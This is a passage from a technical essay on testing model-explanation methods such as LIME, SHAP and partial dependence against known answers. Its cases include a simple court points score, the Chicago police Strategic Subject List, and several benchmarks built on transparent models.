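A prior conviction now seems to count almost six times as much as youth, instead of three times. The fit has an R squared of 0.93, but it gives −1.1 to a defendant whose published score is 0 and 19.1 to one whose score is 25. If half of all defendants had a prior conviction, the fitted weights would be 15, 5 and 5. An auditor comparing two cities that use the same rule could easily mistake a difference between their defendants for a difference between their scores.

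A threshold can have the same effect. If "high risk" meant a score of at least 4, the label would apply to defendants with a prior conviction and at least one of the other two inputs. In the original population, the best additive fit to that label has a weight of 0.75 for a prior conviction and 0.05 for each of the other inputs, a ratio of fifteen to one.

Partial dependence reaches the same weights for $S^2$ by a different route:

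| Input | Average when set to "no" | Average when set to "yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 16.5 | 15 |
| A | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| B | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The agreement is no coincidence. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that it holds for any model with independent inputs and finite variance. Let $f$ be the model, $\mathbb{E}[f]$ its average output, and $c_j$ the partial dependence curve of input $j$ minus that average. The additive function closest to $f$ in mean squared error is

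$$f_{\text{add}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[f] + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

Their proof generalises the step above with 6PA. When inputs are independent, a model can be written as the sum of a constant, a part for each input, a part for each pair of inputs and so on, all uncorrelated with one another. The partial dependence curves are the single-input parts. The remaining parts are interactions, which no additive function can reproduce. The share of the model's variance that $f_{\text{add}}$ reproduces, 0.93 in the example, is therefore an upper limit on the R squared of any additive surrogate in that population.

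Selbæk and Hammer describe this identity as already known and draw new consequences from it. One is that rescaling the curves cannot improve the fit when inputs are independent. If an auditor multiplies each curve by a fitted factor and fidelity on fresh records rises, the inputs probably depend on one another. This test is imperfect because rescaling can also improve noisy or badly estimated curves, and in small samples the gain tends to be slightly negative even when nothing is wrong.

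The theorem fails once inputs are dependent. If the three frequencies stay the same but every defendant with a prior conviction is under 25, partial dependence still returns 15, 2.6 and 2.6, because it averages over all combinations, including older defendants with a prior conviction, who do not exist. The best additive fit to the real defendants has weights of 18, 2 and 2.6 and an R squared of 0.96, against 0.94 for the summed partial dependence curves. Both sets of weights are calculated correctly. The partial dependence weights describe how the formula responds when an input changes, and the additive fit's weights describe the scores of the people in the file.

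If the audited model is additive, partial dependence recovers it however strongly the inputs are correlated. Adding a prior conviction to any record raises S by 3, so the average S also rises by 3. But partial dependence requires query access to the model. On a yes-or-no input, any curve is a straight line between two points. Selbæk and Hammer leave out datasets made up mostly of such inputs because these can't be used to tell which method draws better curves.

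### What LIME returns for a linear model

LIME's coefficients are on a different scale from the model's weights. The standard version for tabular data divides the range of each input into bins, four by default, with about a quarter of the data in each. To make an altered record, it picks a bin at random for each input and draws a value from that bin. It recodes the altered record as a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the value falls into the same bin as in the record being explained. The surrogate is a linear model fitted to these ones and zeros, so each coefficient measures the effect of an input being in the same bin as in the explained record rather than in any other bin.

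Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first theoretical analysis of this procedure, for a slightly simplified version with normally distributed inputs. When the audited model is linear, each LIME coefficient approaches the model's weight for that input times a factor as the number of altered records grows. This weight is the model's gradient, or how fast the output changes with the input. An input with no weight gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, so LIME passes the negative control on linear models.

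LIME does less well on the positive control, because the factor differs from one input to another. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a ten-input model whose output was $10x_1 - 10x_2$. For one record, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for the first input and −4.1 for the second. An auditor who read these as weights would conclude that the first input mattered nearly three times as much as the second.

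The factor also depends on the bandwidth, which sets how quickly LIME discounts altered records as they get further from the original. With a bandwidth of 1, the second input's coefficient was −4.1. With 0.53, it vanished, while the first input's coefficient stayed clearly non-zero. In the same analysis, the surrogate generally gave the wrong output even for the record it was explaining. So LIME can pick out the right inputs despite poor fidelity, the reverse of the surrogates above, which had excellent fidelity but the wrong weights.

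A second analysis by the same two researchers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default software, apart from a small penalty on the coefficients that makes almost no difference at the default settings. Let $\lambda_j$ be the model's weight for input $j$, $p$ the number of bins, $m_b$ the average value that LIME draws in bin $b$, and $b^*$ the bin of the record under explanation. In the limit of many altered records, the coefficient is

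$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\left(m_{b^*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\ne b^*} m_b\right)$$

The coefficient no longer depends on the bandwidth, but it still depends on the bins. For example, suppose an input is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, and the record's value is 1. With four bins, the record's bin averages 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.3. With five bins, the record falls into the middle bin, which averages 0. The other four bins together also average 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the weight. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten evenly spread inputs, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

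The default of four bins does not protect completely, because risk-score inputs are often skewed. If the averages in the four bins were 1, 2, 4 and 9, a record in the third bin would get a coefficient of zero, because the mean of the other three averages is also 4. An auditor who knows the bins can calculate the factor and divide the coefficient by it to recover $\lambda_j$, except where the factor is zero.

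For additive models that are not linear, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each input's LIME coefficient depends only on the model's function of that input. They also prove that LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any input that a bounded model doesn't use, even if the model has interactions. With a decision tree, an input can seem to matter at a point where the tree's output is flat. This happens because LIME measures distance by counting the inputs whose bins differ, so a region far from the record can still raise an input's coefficient if it shares the record's bin on that input.

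The zero for unused inputs holds even when the data are correlated, because LIME draws each input separately. If the auditor can query a score with continuous inputs, using LIME would therefore avoid the error that gave the group marker its 0.3. The theorems do not cover yes-or-no inputs, which LIME samples differently. If the auditor has to run LIME on a surrogate instead, and the surrogate gives weight to an input that the score does not use, LIME will show that input as used, which is true of the surrogate but not of the score.

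## A score known only from its owner's description: the Chicago police list

Tan and colleagues could check every weight in the weapon test because they had calculated the score themselves. Their second test was on a score that a police force had used, and they checked the results against the force's own list of inputs.

The Strategic Subject List rated almost everyone the Chicago police had recently arrested. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that anyone with at least one arrest in the previous four years received a score. The score estimated the person's chance of becoming, within 18 months, a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology under the engineer Miles Wernick built six versions of the model from 2012 onwards,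 and the police ended the programme in November 2019.

In 2017, after a long legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the police released a file, without names, of scores from 0 to 500 for 398,684 people. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the web page for the data, gives eight inputs for "this time frame's version" of the algorithm: age at the latest arrest, times shot, times a victim of aggravated battery or assault, arrests for violence, arrests for narcotics, arrests for unlawful use of a weapon, gang affiliation, and the trend in recent criminal activity. The file also has columns that the score does not use, including race and sex.

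### Sorting the inputs

Tan and colleagues gave their surrogate 16 inputs from this file. The surrogate gave weight to the eight that the police said they used and to none of the others.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, because there are 12,870 ways to divide 16 inputs into two groups of eight. The unused inputs also carried some information about who would be involved in a shooting, since the outcome model gave weight to them. A surrogate that had picked up what predicts shootings, instead of what moves the score, would therefore have failed the test.

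Another method failed on the same file. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) explains one person's score by comparing that person with everyone else in the data, giving more weight to similar people and to larger differences in score. For an 18-year-old with a score of 346, it gave race an influence of 38.6 and the year of last police contact 45.3. Among the eight official inputs, only age had a larger influence. The method treats each input separately, so it assigns some influence to anything correlated with an input the score uses. A fitted surrogate can avoid this because it weighs the inputs against one another.

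The paper concludes that only query access could establish that race is not an input. That is strictly correct, because a direct effect of race could be cancelled out by the effect of something missing from the file. But the surrogate's pass is more informative because at least one other plausible method got the sorting wrong.

Sorting inputs is still a much weaker test than recovering weights. The answer key has 16 yes-or-no entries and no numbers, so a surrogate of the weapon score would have passed with weights of 1, 3 and 1 instead of 3, 1 and 1, or with a minus sign in the wrong place. Tan and colleagues also give no cut-off for how small a weight counts as none, and rely on the "striking difference" between the two sets of curves. That is good enough for age, but not for gang affiliation, which is an official input with hardly any effect.

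### Other reconstructions

The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) fitted a linear regression to the released scores. The score fell by about 40 points for every decade of age. Having been shot or assaulted counted for more than arrests did, and gang affiliation, which applied to 16.3% of the people, barely affected the score. The newspaper called its estimates approximate because the police had not released all the information the algorithm used.

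*How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), an analysis for the research group Upturn, found that age accounted for roughly 89% of the variance in the scores. The newspaper's figure of 40 points a decade is a coefficient, while a share of variance also depends on who is in the file. An event that adds many points but happens to few people accounts for little of the variance. The New York Times estimated that a person with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably score about 20 points more by July. If 1% of the people had been shot (an invented figure), those 20 points would add only about 4 to the variance.

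For age, the corresponding figure is about 2,500. It comes from *FlipTest* (2019), which rescaled all eight inputs to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting a regression. Age got a weight of about −50, and no other input reached 10. The age weight agrees with 40 points a decade if the standard deviation of the ages is about 12.5 years, which is plausible for people with a recent arrest.

The 89% figure is harder to reconcile with other work. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) fitted a linear regression to all eight inputs and explained only about 80% of the variance. Adding seven inputs to age cannot lower the R squared of a least-squares fit on the same records, so the two analyses must have used different records or different methods. The 2018 paper kept 290,085 people after excluding those with missing data and those whose recorded race was neither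 black nor white. Posadas does not describe a method. It is safe to conclude that age dominates the score, but its exact share is uncertain.

All these analysts used the same file, so their agreement about age could not expose anything that the file left out.

### What the designer said

Wernick told South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, that the model calculated the score in two steps. It first rated each person on seven factors, giving the most weight to incidents from the past few months. It then adjusted the ratings of people who had been arrested together, because one person's high score could affect the other's. The released file contains neither the dates of the incidents nor any record of who was arrested with whom.

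The newspaper had asked about a teenager it called John Doe, one of 153 people with the maximum score of 500. He had four drug arrests and had recently been beaten up, but he had never been shot or arrested for violence or a gun offence. Another 240 people with a gang affiliation had similar profiles. Wernick looked him up in the full version of the list and said his score was high because relatively many of the people arrested with him had been involved in shootings. If so, nobody could have worked out his score from the released data.

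Posadas understood that the police "apparently" no longer used co-arrests. The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) supports that view. It describes Version 1 as based on a person's associations with homicide victims, and Version 5 as based on the person's own recent involvement in crime. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that training material written for Version 3 still listed co-arrests as an input, which was "already inaccurate" by Version 5.

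| Version | Inputs, as described | Co-arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2012) | Associations with homicide victims | Central to the score |
| Version 3 | Several, including co-arrests | An input |
| Version 5 (scores from 2016) | Eight | Not on the list of inputs |
| Wernick's account to the newspaper | Seven, without gang affiliation | A second step |
| Version 6 (2019) | Six, without gang affiliation or narcotics arrests | In the data file, apart from the six |

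The released file holds Version 5 scores, including John Doe's 500, and the Inspector General found that the police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Wernick was therefore explaining a Version 5 score, unless he was looking at an unreleased version. His seven factors match neither Version 5 nor Version 6, so he may still have been describing a model in development, which would remove the conflict.

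The two accounts may also be compatible. The police describe "attributes", and an adjustment made after the attributes have been applied need not count as one. Consistent with this reading, the Version 6 file that the Chicago Police Department published has two columns, separate from the six attributes, for how often a person's co-arrestees, and the co-arrestees of those co-arrestees, had been party to violence. The department does not explain on its page whether these columns affected the result. The John Doe case makes it more likely than not that Version 5 had the second step, but it is a single case that a newspaper reported second-hand.

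There is better evidence for weighting by recency. In 2016 the police described Version 5 in terms of how often a person had "recently" been shot or arrested. For Version 6 they said that the published counts were simple totals, while the model weighted each incident by the time since it occurred. If Version 5 did the same, narcotics arrests, for example, have no single correct coefficient, because an arrest last month and an arrest three years ago added different amounts to the score. A surrogate fitted to the totals could only estimate an average of these amounts. It would therefore be impossible to recover the coefficients perfectly from this file, and sorting would be about the most anyone could test.

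### Why the missing-input test found so little

If Wernick was right, Tan and colleagues' test for missing inputs should have come out positive. The test checks whether the surrogate and the outcome model make errors on the same records. For Chicago, the 95% intervals were 0.00 to 0.01 for the Pearson correlation, 0.01 to 0.03 for Spearman and 0.01 to 0.02 for Kendall. The last two exclude zero, but Tan and colleagues considered all three so close to zero that there was "little evidence" of a missing input. The corresponding intervals for COMPAS all start at 0.08 or higher.

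In a file this large, a correlation of 0.02 is unlikely to be chance. It is tiny, but a missing input could matter a great deal to some people and still produce a correlation of that size. Unlike the surrogate of the weapon score, this one has plenty of other errors, and they dilute the correlation. Let $r$ be the share of the surrogate's squared error that comes from the missing input. If its other errors are unrelated to the outcome, the earlier approximation becomes

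$$\rho = d\,\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}$$

where $q$, $p$ and $d$ have the same meanings as before, with people in place of stops.

Suppose the second step added 50 points to the scores of 1% of the people ($q$), and that their chance of involvement in a shooting was 10 percentage points ($d$) higher than expected from the file's inputs. These figures are invented, but $p$ is 3.6%, the share of people on the list who were party to violence, according to Chicago magazine. The additive surrogate's RMSE was 17.2, so $r$ is about 8% and the correlation about 0.015. An adjustment that determined who reached the top of the scale could therefore leave a trace no bigger than the one Tan and colleagues set aside.

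The outcome model may have weakened the test further. Its AUC was 0.95, far above the 0.74 for COMPAS. The file records whether someone was party to violence, which includes having been shot, and the number of times the person was shot is also an input. If Tan and colleagues took their outcome from that record, one input partly defined the outcome, and the outcome model made fewer errors that could correlate with anything.

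The "trend" input could also have hidden the missing dates by acting as a proxy for them. It ranges from −8.2 to 7.3, and Posadas found that it heavily influenced the score, although the police had never explained how they calculated the trend. If it reflects how recent a person's incidents are, both models could infer some of the timing from it.

The remaining possibility is that Version 5 had no second step and therefore no co-arrests for the test to detect, but that would leave the recency weighting unexplained.

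The sorting result fits an adjustment that affected few people, or one with a good stand-in, better than it fits a large omission. When the court in the earlier example withheld an input, the surrogate shifted some of its weight to a group marker that the score did not use. If co-arrests or dates had strongly affected scores across the whole Chicago file, one of the eight unused inputs would probably have picked up some weight in the same way, but none visibly did.

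### What the fidelity figures add

| Kind of surrogate | RMSE on the Chicago score (scale 0–500) |
|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 ± 0.10 |
| Additive | 17.2 ± 0.13 |
| Additive with interactions | 16.5 ± 0.13 |
| Random forest | 14.0 ± 0.28 |

Tan and colleagues note that the linear surrogate performs nearly as well as the additive one, here and for some other scores, and suggest that the models behind these scores might have a very simple form. For Chicago, the random forest's result is evidence against that. Its squared error is about a third lower than the additive surrogate's, with the same inputs. So the file contains structure that the additive surrogate missed, and adding interactions between pairs of inputs captured only about a quarter of it. Recency weighting could produce such structure, because age, trend and the various counts may together carry information about when the incidents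 happened, but so could an ordinary interaction in the formula.

The forest's RMSE on the Chicago score was 2.8% of the scale, compared with 0.2% for a forest on the weapon score, where the inputs were complete and exact. The Chicago error was larger even though there were about three times as many records, so something that determined the scores was either missing from the file or recorded imprecisely.

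Blurring of the released data may explain much of the forest's error. The City of Chicago notes that it de-identified portions of the data for privacy. If it did this by putting ages into ten-year bands, then at 40 points a decade the rounding alone would cause a typical error of about 11.5 points, enough to account for roughly two thirds of the forest's squared error. The Inspector General also found faulty records, such as missing ages and people with more weapons incidents in four years than in ten, though these affected only a small percentage of people. The fidelity figures therefore show that the released inputs do not fully determine the score, but we cannot tell from them how much of the error is due to co-arrests and how much to coarse ages.

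### An owner's description as an answer key

The officials who described the score had limited means of checking their description. When the police told the Inspector General in August 2019 that they would end the programme, they had still not received the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology. Officials also gave conflicting accounts of whether the score used gang affiliation. Chicago magazine reported that the mayor's office said the latest version had dropped it, while the police confirmed in August 2017 that the gang database was one of eight factors. Each statement could be true of a different version, so a tester who relied on either would need to know which version had produced the scores in the file.

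A more basic difficulty is that the police supplied both the data and the description used to check the surrogate. They released columns for the inputs they listed and, on Wernick's account, left the second step out of both. The surrogate could only sort the columns it had into used and unused, so it could agree perfectly with an incomplete description. Its success is good evidence that the police were truthful about the 16 inputs in the file and that the method can tell used inputs from unused ones when they are correlated, but not that the eight inputs were the whole model.

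A failure would have been even harder to interpret. If the surrogate had given weight to race, Tan and colleagues could not have told whether their method was wrong, the police had misdescribed the model, or race was a proxy for the missing data on who was arrested with whom.

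## Benchmarks that run explanation methods on many transparent models

The weapon score and the Chicago score are only two cases, and a method could pass or fail on either because of a quirk of that score. Other studies have run explanation methods on many models, all simple or regular enough for the researchers to work out the right explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues sort evaluation methods into five levels by how far the tester has to intervene, from looking at the explanation alone to controlling the model or the data in advance. White-box checks, which are on the last level, can rate a method in general but not the explanation an auditor has just obtained from a secret score.

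Most methods in these benchmarks need query access, so the results apply only indirectly to a surrogate fitted to a file.

### Weight, contribution or deviation

Researchers disagree about what an input's true contribution is, even for a simple sum. The court's score described earlier adds three points for a prior conviction, one for being under 25 and one for an earlier breach of bail. Suppose 10% of defendants have a prior conviction, half are under 25 and half have breached bail. A defendant under 25 with no conviction and no breach scores 1.

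| Definition of the truth | Prior conviction | Under 25 | Breach of bail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 | 1 | No direct meaning |
| Weight times value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, the score |
| Deviation from the average | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3, the score minus the average score |

All three rows are correct. The weights describe the formula and are the same for everyone. Weight times value is what this defendant's answers add to the score. The deviation, which SHAP estimates, compares this defendant with the average defendant. A prior conviction matters most by weight, but only age matters by weight times value.

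A tester who treats one row as the truth will penalise a method that correctly returns another. Cosine similarity, a common measure, compares the direction of two lists of contributions but not their magnitude, and a perfect match scores 1. Exact SHAP values for this defendant score only 0.65 when compared with weight times value.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) criticise two earlier studies for comparing LIME and SHAP with raw coefficients. For a linear model, a tester can avoid this problem by converting the truth into whatever form the method returns, because the weights and the averages determine the other two rows.

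Some testers have instead used the model's gradient as the ground truth. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object to this in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the work, because a gradient can have the opposite sign to the contribution. For example, age might add two points to the score at 20, while each additional year reduces that contribution.

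### The first benchmarks and their contradictory winners

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, on 20 datasets. Both models' log-odds are sums of one term per input. For logistic regression, each input's true contribution was its weight times its value. They compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one input with values from other records and averages the change in the output.

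Its main measure was the rank correlation between the true and estimated contributions, ignoring their signs. An explanation with every effect backwards could therefore get a perfect 1. For logistic regression, the winner depended on how the researchers had scaled the inputs:

| Scaling of the inputs | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
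| Minmax | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Robust | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The choice of measure mattered too. With standard scaling, LIME came first on both cosine and Euclidean similarity.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found LPI's success surprising and had no explanation for it. Algebraically, LPI and exact SHAP should have tied. For an input with weight $w$, value $x$ and average $\bar x$, LPI returns $w(\bar x-x)$ and exact SHAP returns $w(x-\bar x)$, which differ only in sign, and the measure ignores sign. With standard scaling the average is zero, so both should also have matched weight times value perfectly on numerical inputs. Yet on the Pima diabetes data, which has eight numerical inputs, LPI scored 0.59 and SHAP 0.86. The shortfall must come from how the software calculated the methods or from some other detail of the experiment, not from their definitions, so the ranking is little evidence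 of which method is better in principle.

Carmichael and Scheirer randomly generated 2,000 additive formulas with between 2 and 1,024 inputs, up to 95% of which had no effect. Some formulas included interactions between two or three inputs. The ground truth was the exact amount each term added to the output. For each interaction, they compared this amount with the sum of the explanation's contributions for the inputs involved. This is fair to methods that have no interaction terms, but it can make the test too easy. In the squared version of the court's score, every input interacts with every other, so any explanation with the right total would pass. To flag such cases, Carmichael and Scheirer report a separate measure of how well the terms correspond.

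Errors grew for all five methods as the models gained inputs, interactions, or interactions among more inputs. SHAP had the smallest errors and explained the most models, 91%, compared with 82% for partial dependence and 80% for MAPLE, which fits local linear models with the help of a random forest. SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent inputs, explained 40%, and LIME explained 39%. Many of LIME's failures came from altered records that the formula could not accept, such as a negative number under a logarithm. A points score accepts any combination of answers, so it would not cause these failures. The failures also distorted the averages. LIME appeared to improve with more inputs because the large models it could explain were the simpler ones.

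The same study trained additive models on real data, including records of defendants scored by COMPAS and home-equity loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. The table gives the average cosine distance from the truth, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Data and type of additive model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, smooth curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
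| COMPAS, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| FICO, smooth curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| FICO, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |

SHAP's lead over partial dependence is suspiciously large, because partial dependence recovers the shape of every curve in an additive model. But it gets the level wrong. For the court's score, it returns 1.8 for being under 25. That is the average score if everyone were under 25, and only 1 point of it is due to age. Carmichael and Scheirer corrected SHAP for the same kind of offset by adding back the average of the true contributions, but they describe no such correction for partial dependence. Much of the error in partial dependence is therefore probably a constant that an auditor reading the curve would ignore.

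An explanation's contributions can also add up to the model's output even when the individual contributions are wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the rank correlation between explanations' accuracy about the output and their accuracy about the contributions. It ranged from 0.2 for one FICO model to 1.0 for one COMPAS model.

### Handcrafted networks

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network has one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, an input that cancels another, or an input whose weight depends on a category. Lee and colleagues derived the true contributions by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and measured the mean squared error of each method's contributions against them. The main tests used ten inputs, with ten more for the cancelling behaviour.

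| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Interaction | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Nearly every method was exact on the weighted sum, the case closest to a hand-specified score. Integrated gradients also did well on interactions, but it requires the model's gradients, which outside auditors rarely have.

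KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, yet KernelSHAP's error was more than eight times as large on cancelling inputs and 35 times as large on AND. KernelSHAP did best of the SHAP versions that Carmichael and Scheirer tested, but they had switched off a setting that would have dropped many inputs. Results for "SHAP" therefore depend partly on the program and settings used.

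Tests with known answers are good at exposing software faults. DeepLIFT, another method that needs access to the network, should have ignored inputs that had no effect on one of the networks, but the version in the widely used Captum library had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero. Selbæk and Hammer found a similar problem in LIME's standard software, which stores two copies of its regression coefficients with opposite signs. Reading the wrong copy reverses the sign of every effect. They now guard against this by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input.

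The interaction column also depends on how credit is defined. Suppose a score adds 1 point per unit of debt for most people and 3 points per unit for people with a past default. Someone with a past default and 2 units of debt scores 6. One could credit all 6 points to the debt, since the score would be 0 without it. Shapley values, with zero debt and no default as the baseline, give 4 points to the debt and 2 to the default. Some of the error of Shapley value sampling on interactions may therefore reflect a different division of credit rather than a bad estimate.

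### Logical formulas and the degree of responsibility

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) mainly concerns how to divide credit among inputs. A Boolean formula combines yes-or-no inputs with operators such as AND, OR and NOT. An earlier test by Tritscher and colleagues counted an input as relevant if changing it would change the value of the part of the formula directly above it. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object that this makes neither input relevant in "true OR true", although both matter.

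They instead use an input's degree of responsibility, which is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that one must change before changing that input reverses the result. An input that can never become decisive gets zero.

The court's label from earlier, with "high risk" meaning a score of at least 4, is the formula "prior conviction AND (under 25 OR breach of bail)". For a defendant with all three, the definitions give:

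| Definition | Prior conviction | Under 25 | Breach of bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (Tritscher and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, baseline "no" to everything | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Shapley values also depend on the baseline. A defendant who is under 25 and has breached bail but has no prior conviction is not high risk, and the missing conviction has full responsibility for that result. But if the baseline is "no" to everything, all the Shapley values are zero, because the defendant has the same label as the baseline.

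Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated ten random formulas of each size from 3 to 10 variables and trained a neural network on each until it made no errors. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each method's output with the true responsibilities. This measure treats both as shares of a whole and is 0 for a perfect match. Their new tool, B-ReX, did best. With ten variables and all operators allowed, it had a divergence of 0.072, against 0.105 for integrated gradients, 0.269 for Shapley values and 0.303 for KernelSHAP. When they allowed only AND and OR, the divergences fell to 0.046, 0.075, 0.175 and 0.206, respectively.

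B-ReX had an advantage over the Shapley methods because it is designed to estimate responsibility, which the benchmark used as the truth. The size of that advantage is hard to determine. For the defendant with all three inputs, exact Shapley values diverge from the responsibilities by only about 0.02, far less than the Shapley methods' measured errors, but the divergence would be much larger for a defendant like the second one. The gradient methods had a different handicap, because a formula fixes the network's output only for the permitted input values and the slopes between those values are by-products of training.

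### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) avoid having to define each input's true contribution. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. Their test has four steps:

1. Calculate the explanation on training records.
2. Turn it into one curve per input. SHAP and LIME return separate numbers for each record, so the researchers sort the records into 20 groups by the input's value and average the contributions in each group.
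3. For each new record, read off the curves and add up the readings, plus a constant.
4. Compare the totals with the model's own predictions by R squared.

Only the constant is fitted, so a clever fitting procedure cannot make up for a poor explanation. The definition of a contribution still matters at one step, because LIME's local models give slopes rather than contributions. Selbæk and Hammer therefore multiply each slope by the input's deviation from its average. Without this conversion, LIME's numbers and SHAP's would be on different scales.

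The study used 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines as the models. Besides LIME, SHAP and partial dependence, it tested accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE adds up the model's responses to small changes in an input and so avoids the impossible combinations that partial dependence can create. The results for the real datasets were:

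| Method | R squared, curves as given | R squared after rescaling each curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Much of LIME's deficit came from scale, because its software shrinks coefficients towards zero. Rescaling also cut SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead came from the size of the effects rather than the shape of the curves.

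SHAP beat partial dependence 12 times out of 13 on the real datasets, but did slightly worse on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average, as the projection theorem predicts. Carmichael and Scheirer's generated formulas also had independent inputs, yet SHAP came out ahead there. Selbæk and Hammer centre every curve, so a constant offset cannot count against partial dependence. Their result therefore supports the suspicion that the offset hurt partial dependence in the older benchmark.

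Selbæk and Hammer attribute the reversal entirely to dependence between inputs. However, they report the comparison of SHAP with partial dependence only for real data and for synthetic data with independent inputs, which differ in other ways too. They do not report it for their synthetic data with correlated inputs. Partial dependence did get worse on those data. When the correlation between inputs was 0.85, its curves reproduced the neural network with an R squared of only 0.54, which rescaling raised to about 0.81. Selbæk and Hammer also left out one real dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly that the result dominated the averages. Including that dataset would have widened SHAP's lead.

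Selbæk and Hammer's test favors the curves that give the best reconstruction. With correlated inputs and interactions, as in the squared court score, these can differ from the curves that best describe the formula. An auditor who wants to know what a prior conviction adds, all else being equal, might still prefer partial dependence.

### Quality measures that prefer a damaged explanation

An auditor who doesn't know a model's formula has to judge an explanation by a general measure of quality. Selbæk and Hammer tested six such measures, including their own R squared, by deliberately damaging explanations. They added noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's values, which kept the effects' sizes but matched them to the wrong input values. A sound measure should rate the intact explanation higher than the damaged one, which random guessing would do half the time.

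| Measure | What it rewards | Intact preferred to mild noise | Intact preferred to shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Matching the change in output when groups of inputs are replaced | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| R squared of the rebuilt predictions | Reproducing the model on new records | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Changing little when a record changes slightly | 95.7% | 95.6% |
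| Infidelity | Matching the change in output under small random changes | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Concentrating on few inputs | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Concentrating on few inputs, measured by entropy | 34.1% | 28.3% |

The damaged version usually scored better on sparseness and complexity, because noise tends to exaggerate a few inputs, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. Neither metric is meant to measure truth, and Dembinsky and colleagues treat conciseness as a separate aim from fidelity. But a reader could mistake a good score on either metric for a sign of accuracy.

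The result for infidelity is more worrying because infidelity is supposed to measure faithfulness. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the result to the metric responding mainly to the size of effects, which shuffling preserves. That would explain a result near 50%, but not one that clearly favors the shuffled version.

Max-sensitivity did well because noise and shuffling make curves jagged, and jagged curves change abruptly from one record to the next. This has little to do with accuracy, since an explanation that gave every input zero would be perfectly stable and get the best possible score.

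The damage in these tests also omits the error that matters most in an audit, which is moving weight from one input to a correlated one. In the hospital file, a tester could move the three points from diabetes to insulin, and the R squared would stay at 1. Faithfulness correlation would probably detect the change because it queries the model on altered records, but an auditor who has only a file cannot calculate it for the audited model.

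## Models trained on data from a known function

Most models that need an audit learned their rule from data. To test explanation methods on such models, some researchers write down a function, generate data from it and train a network on the data. But they can't be sure that the network learned the function.

### The blame problem

Suppose a tester generates data from the court's score, $S = 3P + A + B$, and trains a network on them. If a surrogate of the network gives breaches of bail (B) a weight of 0.6 instead of 1, the tester cannot tell from this weight alone whether the surrogate misrepresented the network or the network learned 0.6. Rahnama (2023) calls this uncertainty the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

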